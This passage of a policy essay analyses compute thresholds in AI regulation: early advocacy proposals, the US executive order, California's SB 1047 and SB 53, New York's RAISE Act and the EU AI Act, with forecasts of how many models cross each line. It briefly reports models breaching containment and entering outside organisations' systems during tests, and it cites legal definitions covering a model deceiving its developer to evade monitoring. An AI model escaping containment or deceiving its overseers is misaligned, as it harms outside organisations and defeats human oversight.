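| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | More powerful than GPT-4 | Stop training for six months | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Impossible to test as written |
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | 10^23 FLOP, 80 billion parameters or 70% on MMLU | Special rules for "powerful" systems | BLOOM, July 2022 | Too early |
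| The Future Society, 2023 | 10^23 FLOP or 68% on MMLU | Monitor and be able to withdraw | BLOOM, July 2022 | Too early |
| Center for AI Policy, 2023 | 70% on MMLU | Licence | Fine-tuned Llama 2, 2023 | Wrong measure, too early |
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 | 10^24 FLOP | Register and test monthly | Falcon 180B, September 2023 | Low, but usable as a filter |
| ControlAI | 10^25 FLOP | Licence before training | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Too early for a licence |

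Open-weight models had thus passed the two lowest compute thresholds before anyone proposed them. They passed the exam-score thresholds soon after. The MMLU score of Meta's best open-weight model rose from 68.9% in July 2023 to about 82% in April 2024 and 87% in July 2024.

Models also became smaller. In 2026, anyone can download OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a model from August 2025 that scores about 85% on MMLU and runs on a good laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI used roughly a tenth as much computing time to train it as it used for the larger gpt-oss-120b. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimates the larger model's training compute at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which implies about 5 × 10^23 for the smaller one. MIRI also estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, so training gpt-oss-20b would cost perhaps half a million. The 2023 proposal would have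 required a licence for such a model because of its exam score, but the 2024 bill would not have applied to it, because its training used too little compute.

Open-weight models at GPT-4's level, with removable safeguards, have been public since 2024, and nobody has traced a catastrophe to one. This is evidence against requiring licences at that level, but much weaker evidence about the far more capable models of 2026. It also does not settle the signatories' worries about propaganda and jobs, which depend on how widely people use AI rather than on one training run.

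### The defence that the line bought time

The proposers anticipated this objection and argued at the time for setting limits before models became dangerous. Larsen wrote in 2023 that probably no existing model was capable of catastrophe and that his threshold was "deliberately set well before catastrophe". He needed a legal definition wide enough to include any model that might turn out to be dangerous. In its *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), a submission to the US Commerce Department, MIRI likewise considered the systems of the day unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk and wanted to set a precedent for later ones. Aguirre compared waiting for clear danger to braking when a car's front wheels are already over a cliff.

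So it is wrong to fault these people for a disaster they did not forecast. But if a limit is meant to gain time, its supporters have to show that people would use the time well and that a less restrictive rule would not gain as much. Six months was a short time to invent safety protocols that nobody yet knew how to write. A registration duty would also have set a precedent, without taking useful models away from thousands of researchers and small developers. The monthly checks in the 2024 bill meet this standard fairly well, but the 70% licence does not.

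### Why a cap would sit below the danger

MIRI later made a more careful case for a low threshold. Its Technical Governance Team drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until someone can build it safely. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring from 10^22 FLOP upwards. The ban would cover models like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, although MIRI did not consider even the frontier models of the time dangerous in the relevant sense.

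MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but it argues that a dangerous model may be impossible to contain by the time anyone can test it. The proposed agreement therefore limits compute instead.

Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. Scaling laws are formulas that use training compute to predict how well a model will guess the next piece of text, but there is no reliable way to convert that accuracy into an ability such as doing AI research unaided. The formulas also assume fixed methods and data, and both keep improving. A regulator who set the cap at the best estimate of the danger point would have a good chance of setting it too high, and might not be able to correct the mistake. MIRI therefore wants a wide margin between the cap and that estimate, and compares the problem to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance.

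The comparison assumes that there is a cliff and that stopping does much less harm than going over it. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away, or easy to control, will mostly see the benefits that stopping would give up. MIRI acknowledges that a cap that is too low would "leave a huge amount of value on the table". In the earlier formula, *p* > *C*/(*rL*), the loss *L* is so large that even a small *p* justifies a large *C*, provided that *r* is not close to zero. The size of *r* depends on whether every country with enough chips joins and complies.

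### Why the cap would have to fall

Algorithmic progress would wear away the margin. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year, and thinks the recent pace is faster. It expected the agreement to take one or two years to come into force. After two years at the threefold rate, a developer could do with 10^24 FLOP what had taken 9 × 10^24 before, which is more than DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B used. To hold capability where it was on the first day, the cap would have to shrink at the same rate:

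cap after *t* years = 10^24 / 3^*t* FLOP

In 2023, a commenter on the Center for AI Policy's announcement noticed this problem and suggested halving the threshold every year. A fixed schedule is easy to write into law, but it will be wrong whenever progress speeds up or slows down. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes that an expert panel revise the threshold instead. The panel would track a broad set of capability tests and adjust the threshold whenever a model matched an earlier score with less compute. The paper argues that capability tests can't serve as the main trigger because they miss dangers nobody has thought of, but that they can show how fast a compute threshold is going out of date.

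The cap might itself speed up the decline. A commenter on *On the Gladstone Report* argued that once the law limits FLOP, researchers have a strong reason to get more out of each one, and compute becomes a worse measure of danger. MIRI's proposed agreement would therefore restrict research as well, and monitored training runs could use only methods that existed before the agreement took effect. If those restrictions held, the cap could stay where it was. But they would be far harder to police than a limit on data centres, because a better algorithm can start as one person's idea.

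Without such a ban, the cap would fall to 10^22 FLOP under the formula in a little over four years. By MIRI's figures, sixteen Nvidia H100 chips would need two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so they would finish a run of 10^22 FLOP in about a week. MIRI doubts that inspectors could reliably find a cluster that small.

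## The 10^26 line in American law

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of fast computers, and officials had to raise the limits repeatedly because ordinary machines kept exceeding them. A cap on AI training compute would instead have to fall over time.

### Speed limits for computers

American officials worried that foreign governments would use supercomputers to simulate nuclear explosions, work on encryption and direct armies in battle, so companies needed a licence to export a machine above a set speed. The unit was millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which measures a machine's maximum speed rather than the total work it does.

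McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, trace the limits on computer exports. The Commerce Department required a licence for computers above 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) in 1992 and above 1,500 in 1994. From 1996 the limit depended on the buyer's country, and civilian buyers in places such as China, Russia and India could buy computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. By 2002 that limit was 190,000. New desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the 1992 limit.

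Officials were following the market. The limit of 190,000 MTOPS matched the performance of a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips, and the chip's launch reportedly prompted the change. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress, criticised the White House for justifying increases by what other countries could already buy. The White House had not explained how specific military uses at the new level would affect American security. The auditors also found that the controls no longer worked. The limit for China and Russia was 28,000 MTOPS, but engineers had linked uncontrolled machines into clusters that reached about 70,000.

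President Clinton came to agree that there was no meaningful standard. In January 2001 he supported ending the controls, but a statute required him to keep them. Others defended MTOPS, arguing that an imperfect benchmark was better than none. The government replaced MTOPS in 2006, conceding in the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) that the unit had "significant shortcomings in the ranking of computers".

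So each limit went out of date within a couple of years, and nobody could tell from a new limit whether the danger had changed or only what shops sold. Both problems are relevant to the threshold the government chose for AI.

### The executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) required the Commerce Department to collect reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Both floating-point and integer (whole-number) operations counted, so a developer could not avoid reporting by changing the type of arithmetic.

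Companies had to report their current and planned training runs, who held the model's parameters, and how they protected the training runs and parameters from attack. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to misuse a model. Until the government issued testing guidance, these reports had to cover four dangers: help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not prevent a company from training or releasing a model.

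The order placed a second duty on owners of large computing clusters, meaning those in a single data centre with a theoretical top speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster performs 10^26 operations in about twelve days and 10^23 in about seventeen minutes. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024), a reprint of an Associated Press story, mistakenly described 10^26 as a number of operations per second rather than a total. That speed would be a million times the order's threshold for clusters.

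The Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to AI companies on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would require companies to report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. The proposal kept the 10^26 line, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule. Companies' answers were confidential, so outsiders can't judge whether officials learned anything useful from them.

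### Where the numbers came from

The order does not explain either number, but the origin of 10^26 can be partly traced. Pistillo and colleagues list two earlier proposals from RAND, an American research organisation that advises the government. In April 2023 its president, Jason Matheny, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that companies report training runs above 10^27 operations. In September his colleague Jeff Alstott proposed 10^26 to another subcommittee.

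RAND also helped with the order itself. In a hostile letter of September 2024, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) cited Politico's reporting that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, particularly for section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. The senator also accused RAND of planning to censor Americans. The drafting history does not support that accusation, but it makes it likely that the 10^26 in the order came from Alstott's proposal or from the same people.

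The 10^26 threshold is about five times GPT-4's estimated training compute. This is consistent with an aim of exempting every existing model while giving the government notice of the next generation before it arrived. The order does not link 10^26 to any particular ability, such as helping to make a weapon.

The line is lower for biological models because they are much smaller than general ones. A general line at 10^23 would have been unworkable because, by Pistillo and colleagues' count, more than 200 models of any kind had passed that level by the middle of 2024, up from two in 2017.

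### What had crossed by January 2025

No publicly available model was known to have passed 10^26 while the order was in force. The largest known ones, such as Llama 3.1 405B, had used less than half that much compute. A model probably first crossed the line in the order's last weeks. In early January 2025, Elon Musk announced that xAI had finished pre-training Grok 3 with ten times the compute of Grok 2. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 2 used about 3 × 10^25, which would put Grok 3 near 3 × 10^26. xAI released Grok 3 in February, a month after the order was repealed.

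The biological line had a different history, because a model had crossed it before Biden signed the order. In July 2023 the Chinese company BioMap and Tsinghua University described xTrimoPGLM, a protein model with 100 billion parameters, which they trained on about a trillion tokens:

6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

That is six times the line. An American company, EvolutionaryScale, followed in June 2024 with ESM3, whose largest version took about 10^24 FLOP to train. Evo 2, a DNA model that anyone can download, came out a month after the repeal and took about twice as much compute as ESM3.

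The largest biological models therefore did exceed the biological line, though an American reporting duty could do little about the one in China. The line's weakness was that it applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data. Pistillo and colleagues pass on a warning that a general model could train on every known protein sequence and still avoid the biological line, because most of its data would be ordinary text. They add that inspectors would struggle to verify how much of a model's data was biological.

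Compute is also a crude guide to what a biological model can do with a pathogen. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants to make the model worse at designing such viruses. An otherwise identical model trained with those genomes would have used nearly the same compute and might have been far more dangerous. A reporting duty could have revealed such differences, since the government would have asked about each model's tests. No later American law has restored the 10^23 threshold, so a developer of a specialised biological model now faces no compute threshold.

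### California's first attempt

In February 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047, which used the same 10^26 threshold but imposed much heavier duties. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down completely, and hire outside auditors. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly severe harm, and the state could have sued them.

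Wiener defended the number as a way to leave out models that were known to be harmless. He wrote that existing public models had already been tested for highly hazardous abilities and that the bill would not cover them. The argument has merit. If researchers have examined everything below a line and found little danger, the line separates models whose risks are known from models whose risks are not, and legislators can draw it without knowing exactly where danger begins.

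During the debate, legislators added a requirement that training also cost more than $100 million, to reassure small companies. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model would come under the bill only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

At first the cost test would have changed little, since MIRI's cost estimate implies about $100 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP. But as computing got cheaper, the test would have raised the effective threshold, while algorithmic progress gave a reason to lower it. Once the price per operation had halved, for example, a developer could have performed 2 × 10^26 operations for $100 million without coming under the bill. The bill did allow a state agency to revise the compute figure.

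Opponents objected to the threshold for several reasons. The investor Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer required a model that large. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, thought the measure was well intentioned but already becoming obsolete as developers did more with smaller models. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a paper by Cohere, which sells language models, argued that no existing model was likely to meet the thresholds then in use, so they might draw attention away from harms that were already happening. It also predicted that developers would game the threshold. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who supported the bill, conceded that thresholds did not capture exactly what regulators wanted, but he thought this was a poor argument for doing nothing, much as the defenders of MTOPS had.

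Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

He was right about small models. ESM3, trained with a hundredth of the compute in the bill's threshold, is the kind of system the bill would have missed. But this is a reason to add a second trigger for specialised models, as Biden's order had done, while still regulating the largest ones.

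### The number in an export rule

The figure next appeared in a federal rule on chip exports that the Biden administration issued in its last week in office. Besides restricting sales of advanced chips, the rule would have required a licence to send abroad the parameters of any model trained with 10^26 operations or more. It exempted models whose developers had published the parameters, as well as unpublished models less powerful than the best open-weight one.

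The effective line would therefore have risen automatically as open-weight models improved. American officials did the same thing manually in the 1990s, when they raised the MTOPS limit to match what foreign buyers could get elsewhere. This makes sense for an export control, since a licence achieves little if the buyer can download a better model for free. As a safety rule, it would have the same flaw as the 70% exam score, which tracked Meta's releases rather than any danger.

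The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, days before most companies had to comply.

### The two state laws

On 29 September 2025, a year to the day after his veto, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. It uses the same 10^26 threshold but has no threshold for training cost. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December. The version the legislature had passed in June would have banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Hochul removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

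| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Companies with the full duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
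| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. Heim and Koessler, by contrast, would exclude such refinements. Including them makes the threshold harder to evade, because a developer can't stay below it by stopping pre-training just short of 10^26 operations and calling the remaining training something else.

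Anyone who trains or begins to train such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer must publish a report on the intended uses and restrictions of each new model it releases. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, and it may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, through such means as a weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Critical safety incidents include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

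A frontier developer counts as large, and has extra duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets its own capability thresholds and what it does when a model reaches them. The company must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models it uses only internally.

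California uses a compute threshold to identify the companies and lets them set the capability thresholds. The law does not require any particular safeguard, so a company can have a weak framework without breaking the law, as long as it publishes and follows it. This is close to the "initial filter" that Heim and Koessler recommend, except that no regulator then examines the model and decides which safeguards it needs.

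SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department can't change them itself, so the legislature must pass a new law. Biden's order had let the Commerce Secretary revise the threshold directly, which would have been quicker. New York's act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and report annually.

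### What the line catches in late 2026

The 10^26 threshold worked well for about three years as a way to pick out frontier models. When Biden chose it, no model had reached it. If training compute had grown fourfold a year from GPT-4's level, as Heim and Koessler's figure implies, a model would have crossed it around May 2024. The first known crossings came about eight months later, so governments had somewhat more warning than the Biden administration could have expected.

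Estimates now put the training compute of leading models near 10^27 FLOP, ten times the line. That compute has grown a little less than threefold a year since GPT-4. If that rate continues, leading models will use nearly 100 times the line by the end of 2028, and the line will no longer single out the most advanced systems.

This does little harm for now, because the revenue test limits the full duties to a few companies. These almost certainly include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Other large technology companies will join them if they train a model above 10^26. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders often have to guess. A smaller company that can raise about $100 million for one training run has only the lighter duties.

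The revenue test identifies laboratories that can afford the paperwork, but it is a worse measure of danger than compute. A laboratory could have billions of dollars from investors, a model as strong as any in the world and hardly any customers. It would not have to publish a safety framework or assess the risks of using the model internally. Such laboratories may be rare, but a legislator worried about catastrophe would particularly want information from them. The law would cover them if the test counted money spent on training as well as revenue.

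Efficient developers can also stay below the compute threshold. DeepSeek-R1 took only about 4% of that amount, and Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that training thresholds ignore the computing a model does when it answers. California's threshold was never a direct measure of a model's abilities, and nobody has shown that danger begins at 10^26 or is absent at 10^25.

Whether that matters depends on what the number triggers. Suppose the duties in SB 53 cost a large developer $2 million a year and avert only 1% of an expected loss of $50 billion. By the rule *p* > *C*/(*rL*), they are worth having if the yearly probability of that loss exceeds 0.4%, far below the 20% that a ban costing $5 billion would require. A number chosen with as little evidence as 10^26 can justify duties like these but not a ban. SB 1047 fell between the two. Its duty to withhold a model that posed an unreasonable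 risk depended on a judgement about that model as well as on the number.

California's first review is due within weeks. The Department of Technology could recommend a higher line, to keep the law aimed at the most advanced models, or a lower one, because developers now get more out of each operation. In the 1990s, pressure to change the limit on computers came almost entirely from companies that wanted to sell more of them, and the limit only went up. A better reason to raise California's line would be several years of test results showing little danger from models between 10^26 and 10^27. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, which gives the department some of that evidence, but the companies write the summaries themselves.

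## The European Union's 10^25 line

The European Union's AI Act sets its compute threshold at a tenth of California's and New York's and attaches heavier duties to it. The law presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", and classifies every model with such capabilities as having systemic risk. Systemic risk roughly means that the model could do harm across the EU, for instance to public health, security or fundamental rights.

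The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, but it uses a fixed amount of training compute to identify the models that have them. When negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, the definition and the threshold covered nearly the same models. They no longer do, and much of the argument about the threshold comes from that mismatch.

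### Duties and ways out

Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines lists further duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also protect the model and its hardware against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules. The exemptions for open-source models don't apply to models with systemic risk.

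A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notification, it may argue that the model falls short of the most advanced ones and should be exempt from the extra duties. The provider bears the burden of proof, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects the argument, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a provider that delays compliance while waiting for the decision takes a risk.

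The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. The criteria include the size and quality of the training data and the number of businesses and people who use the model. If officials noticed it, DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, could come under the rules this way.

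The European Commission must amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, according to the text of the law on its *Article 51* page. It would do so by a delegated act, which changes details of a law without a new round of legislation.

### Where the number came from

The drafters of the Act first planned to regulate AI systems by how people use them, regardless of the underlying technology. After ChatGPT appeared during negotiations, lawmakers added separate rules for the models behind such products. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) calls these rules' use of one-dimensional compute thresholds a significant departure from the original approach.

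The Act does not explain why the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives only the aim of capturing the most advanced models, which a handful of companies made at the time. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counts four models above the threshold in 2023, the largest of which was Google's Gemini Ultra at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4, at an estimated 2 × 10^25, was also above it.

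The European threshold was therefore just below the best models of the day, while the White House had set its own just above them a few weeks earlier. A threshold just below the most advanced models was a reasonable starting point for a law about them, but it was bound to go out of date as models grew.

### The guidelines on counting

In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on which models count as general-purpose and who is responsible for a modified model. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

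A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The draft guidelines had suggested 10^22. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 after about 17 trillion tokens. The guidelines give eight examples, with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters and training compute from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A model above 10^23 may still be too narrow to count, for example if it only transcribes speech, and a versatile model below it may count.

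A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, it has to document only its own changes. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning usually uses about 1% of the original compute, which for this model would be about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Few current modifications are likely to reach the limit, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

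The modifier often can't know or estimate how much compute the original model took. If the original is a model with systemic risk, the limit is then a third of 10^25 FLOP, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. If a developer has published that it trained such a model with 10^27 FLOP, a modifier can use up to 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP before becoming a provider, which is 33 times the systemic-risk threshold. Oddly, the limit is a hundred times lower if the developer keeps the figure secret.

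Neither limit is a good measure of danger, since a little fine-tuning can strip a model of its safeguards. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose measuring how much the model's behaviour has changed instead. Behavioural change is more relevant to danger, but measuring it requires testing, which is much harder for a company than checking how much compute it used.

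### How many models will cross

In April 2025 Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed the European and American thresholds by the end of 2028. They started with the total computing power available for AI, which they considered easier to predict than individual models. One forecast was that it would grow 3.4-fold a year, while training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models had grown 6.3-fold a year. They averaged the two rates, giving the first three times the weight of the second, and got about 4.1-fold a year.

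Next they assumed that developers would use 40% of the total to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% for models released in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes using the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used about 90% of it and models 10 to 100 times smaller than the largest used most of the rest. A program then drew random models in each size class until they had used up that class's compute.

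The result depends heavily on how much of the year's training compute goes into the largest model. If that model takes half, at most two developers can train on that scale, but if it takes 5%, up to twenty can. Kumar and Manning varied this share and other assumptions over 1,000 runs. The table gives the median forecasts, followed in brackets by the range that contained 90% of the runs. The middle columns are running totals, while the last column counts only models released that year.

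| Year | Above 10^25 by year's end | Above 10^26 by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and the true counts all fell within the predicted ranges. This is a weak test because they had fitted the method to data from the same years. Their forecast for the end of 2024 was 23 models above 10^25, and Epoch AI counted 24. This is better evidence, although Kumar and Manning had given the program the actual size of that year's largest model.

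A reliable total for 2026 is hard to establish. Epoch AI counted 30 models above 10^25 in April 2025, six of them released in the previous two months. At that rate, the total would reach about 90 by the end of 2026, somewhat above the median forecast and well inside the range. There is little sign of a slowdown. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the line in the coming months. Some Chinese models fall outside the Act because they never reach the European market, and it is unclear whether video generators count as general-purpose.

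The last column of the table shows the advantage of a relative threshold, which moves with the largest model. A regulator that covered every new model within a factor of ten of the largest would oversee about 15 a year, while the number crossing 10^25 each year would rise from 32 in 2026 to 48 in 2028. A relative threshold also fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities better than a fixed one.

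But a relative threshold can release a model from the rules even though the model hasn't changed. Suppose the largest model took 10^27 FLOP and the rules begin at a tenth of that, 10^26. If one company then trains a model with 5 × 10^27, any new model between 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 is exempt, even if it could help someone make a weapon. Regulators would also need to know the size of the largest model, which its developer may want to keep secret. Kumar and Manning note that the choice between a relative and a fixed threshold depends partly on whether the risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its distance to the frontier. A relative threshold makes sense for dangers nobody has seen before, since those should appear first in the largest models, but a fixed one is better for a known danger such as help with a pathogen.

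### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, request access to models and test them. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A few days before these powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that would use them had 36 people.

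The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

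He was responding to incidents that summer in which models got into outside organisations' systems during tests. The AI Office has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model breached containment and what they changed afterwards. The scientific panel, which the Commission appointed in June, contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that formal cases against both companies could open in December or January.

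These cases may test when the duties begin, but not the threshold itself, because both companies' leading models are far above 10^25. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites *New York Times* reporting that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which leaves it unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. According to the Commission's FAQ, however, providers must assess systemic risks from development as well as from use. If the exemption covers the incidents, the Act gives the Commission early notice of a large model but little power over what the model does before release.

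### Whether to move the number

The consolidated text of July 2026, which includes the latest amendments to the Act, keeps the threshold at 10^25. The Commission has been considering a change for more than a year, but in April it had still not committed to one. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher number to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note put a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026 and gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. This order is unfortunate because a higher threshold would make the Commission more dependent on the other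 criteria to catch dangerous models below it.

The scientific panel's first areas of work include cyber risk, manipulation and loss of control, but the Commission's report on its November meeting does not mention compute. More detailed proposals come from studies for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend reviewing the threshold regularly, with advice from expert groups. Another approach would combine a model's scores on several benchmarks into one measure of capability and base the threshold on that.

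CADE Project's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a third proposal, which is to count how many people use a model. This would suit dangers such as political persuasion, where a less capable model with 100 million users may matter more than a highly capable one with few. It would not identify a model with few users that just one of them could turn into a weapon.

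The strongest reason for keeping the number low is algorithmic progress. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, as in the estimate MIRI cites, then 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 can achieve what would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 in late 2023, more than five times the compute Google used for Gemini Ultra. On that estimate, models at the threshold are far more capable than when the negotiators chose it, even though they are further behind the best models. This is a reason to lower the number if the concern is what a model can do, regardless of how it compares with its rivals. A low threshold is also an easy way to learn which models exist, and a provider can ask the Commission to exempt a harmless one.

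Models like Llama 3.1 405B are on the other side. It took about a twenty-sixth of the compute of today's leading models. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Unless Meta wins an exemption, it will then have to assess and reduce the risks of a model that anyone has been able to download for three years. The duty to protect the model against theft makes little sense here. In the formula *p* > *C*/(*rL*), *r* is close to zero, because Meta can't take back the copies. Small companies have a further complaint, because MIRI estimates that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs around $10 million, and the Act has no revenue test like California's to spare them the full duties.

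Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exclude about 53 of the 77 models in the median forecast for 2026. That would help an office with a few dozen staff, but it would also miss the efficient models that algorithmic progress makes more dangerous. A better arrangement, similar to Heim and Koessler's initial filter, would require only a notification and test results at 10^25, and reserve the other duties for models near the frontier or with worrying results. The Commission probably can't introduce this alone, because Article 51 lets it change the threshold and add benchmarks but not rewrite the duties.

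## o1, DeepSeek and the weakened link between compute and capability

A compute threshold is useful only if training compute is a fair guide to what a model can do. That guide was fair in late 2023, when the White House and the European Union chose their thresholds. Developers have since found several ways to make a model more capable with little extra training. The best-known examples are OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, and R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released four months later. R1 did about as well as o1 on mathematics and programming tests, though it was trained with less than half the compute specified in the European threshold.

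### Why compute was a fair guide

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible token. Its loss is the average of −log *p* over many tokens, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss.

Scaling laws predict the loss from the training compute. A simple version is

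loss = *E* + *A* / *C*^*α*

Here *C* is the training compute, *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove because text is never fully predictable, and *A* and *α* are constants that researchers fit to small training runs. If *α* is 0.15, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the loss above *E*, and another tenfold increase removes about 30% of what is left. Each further reduction of the same size takes more compute, but a developer can forecast the loss before training the model.

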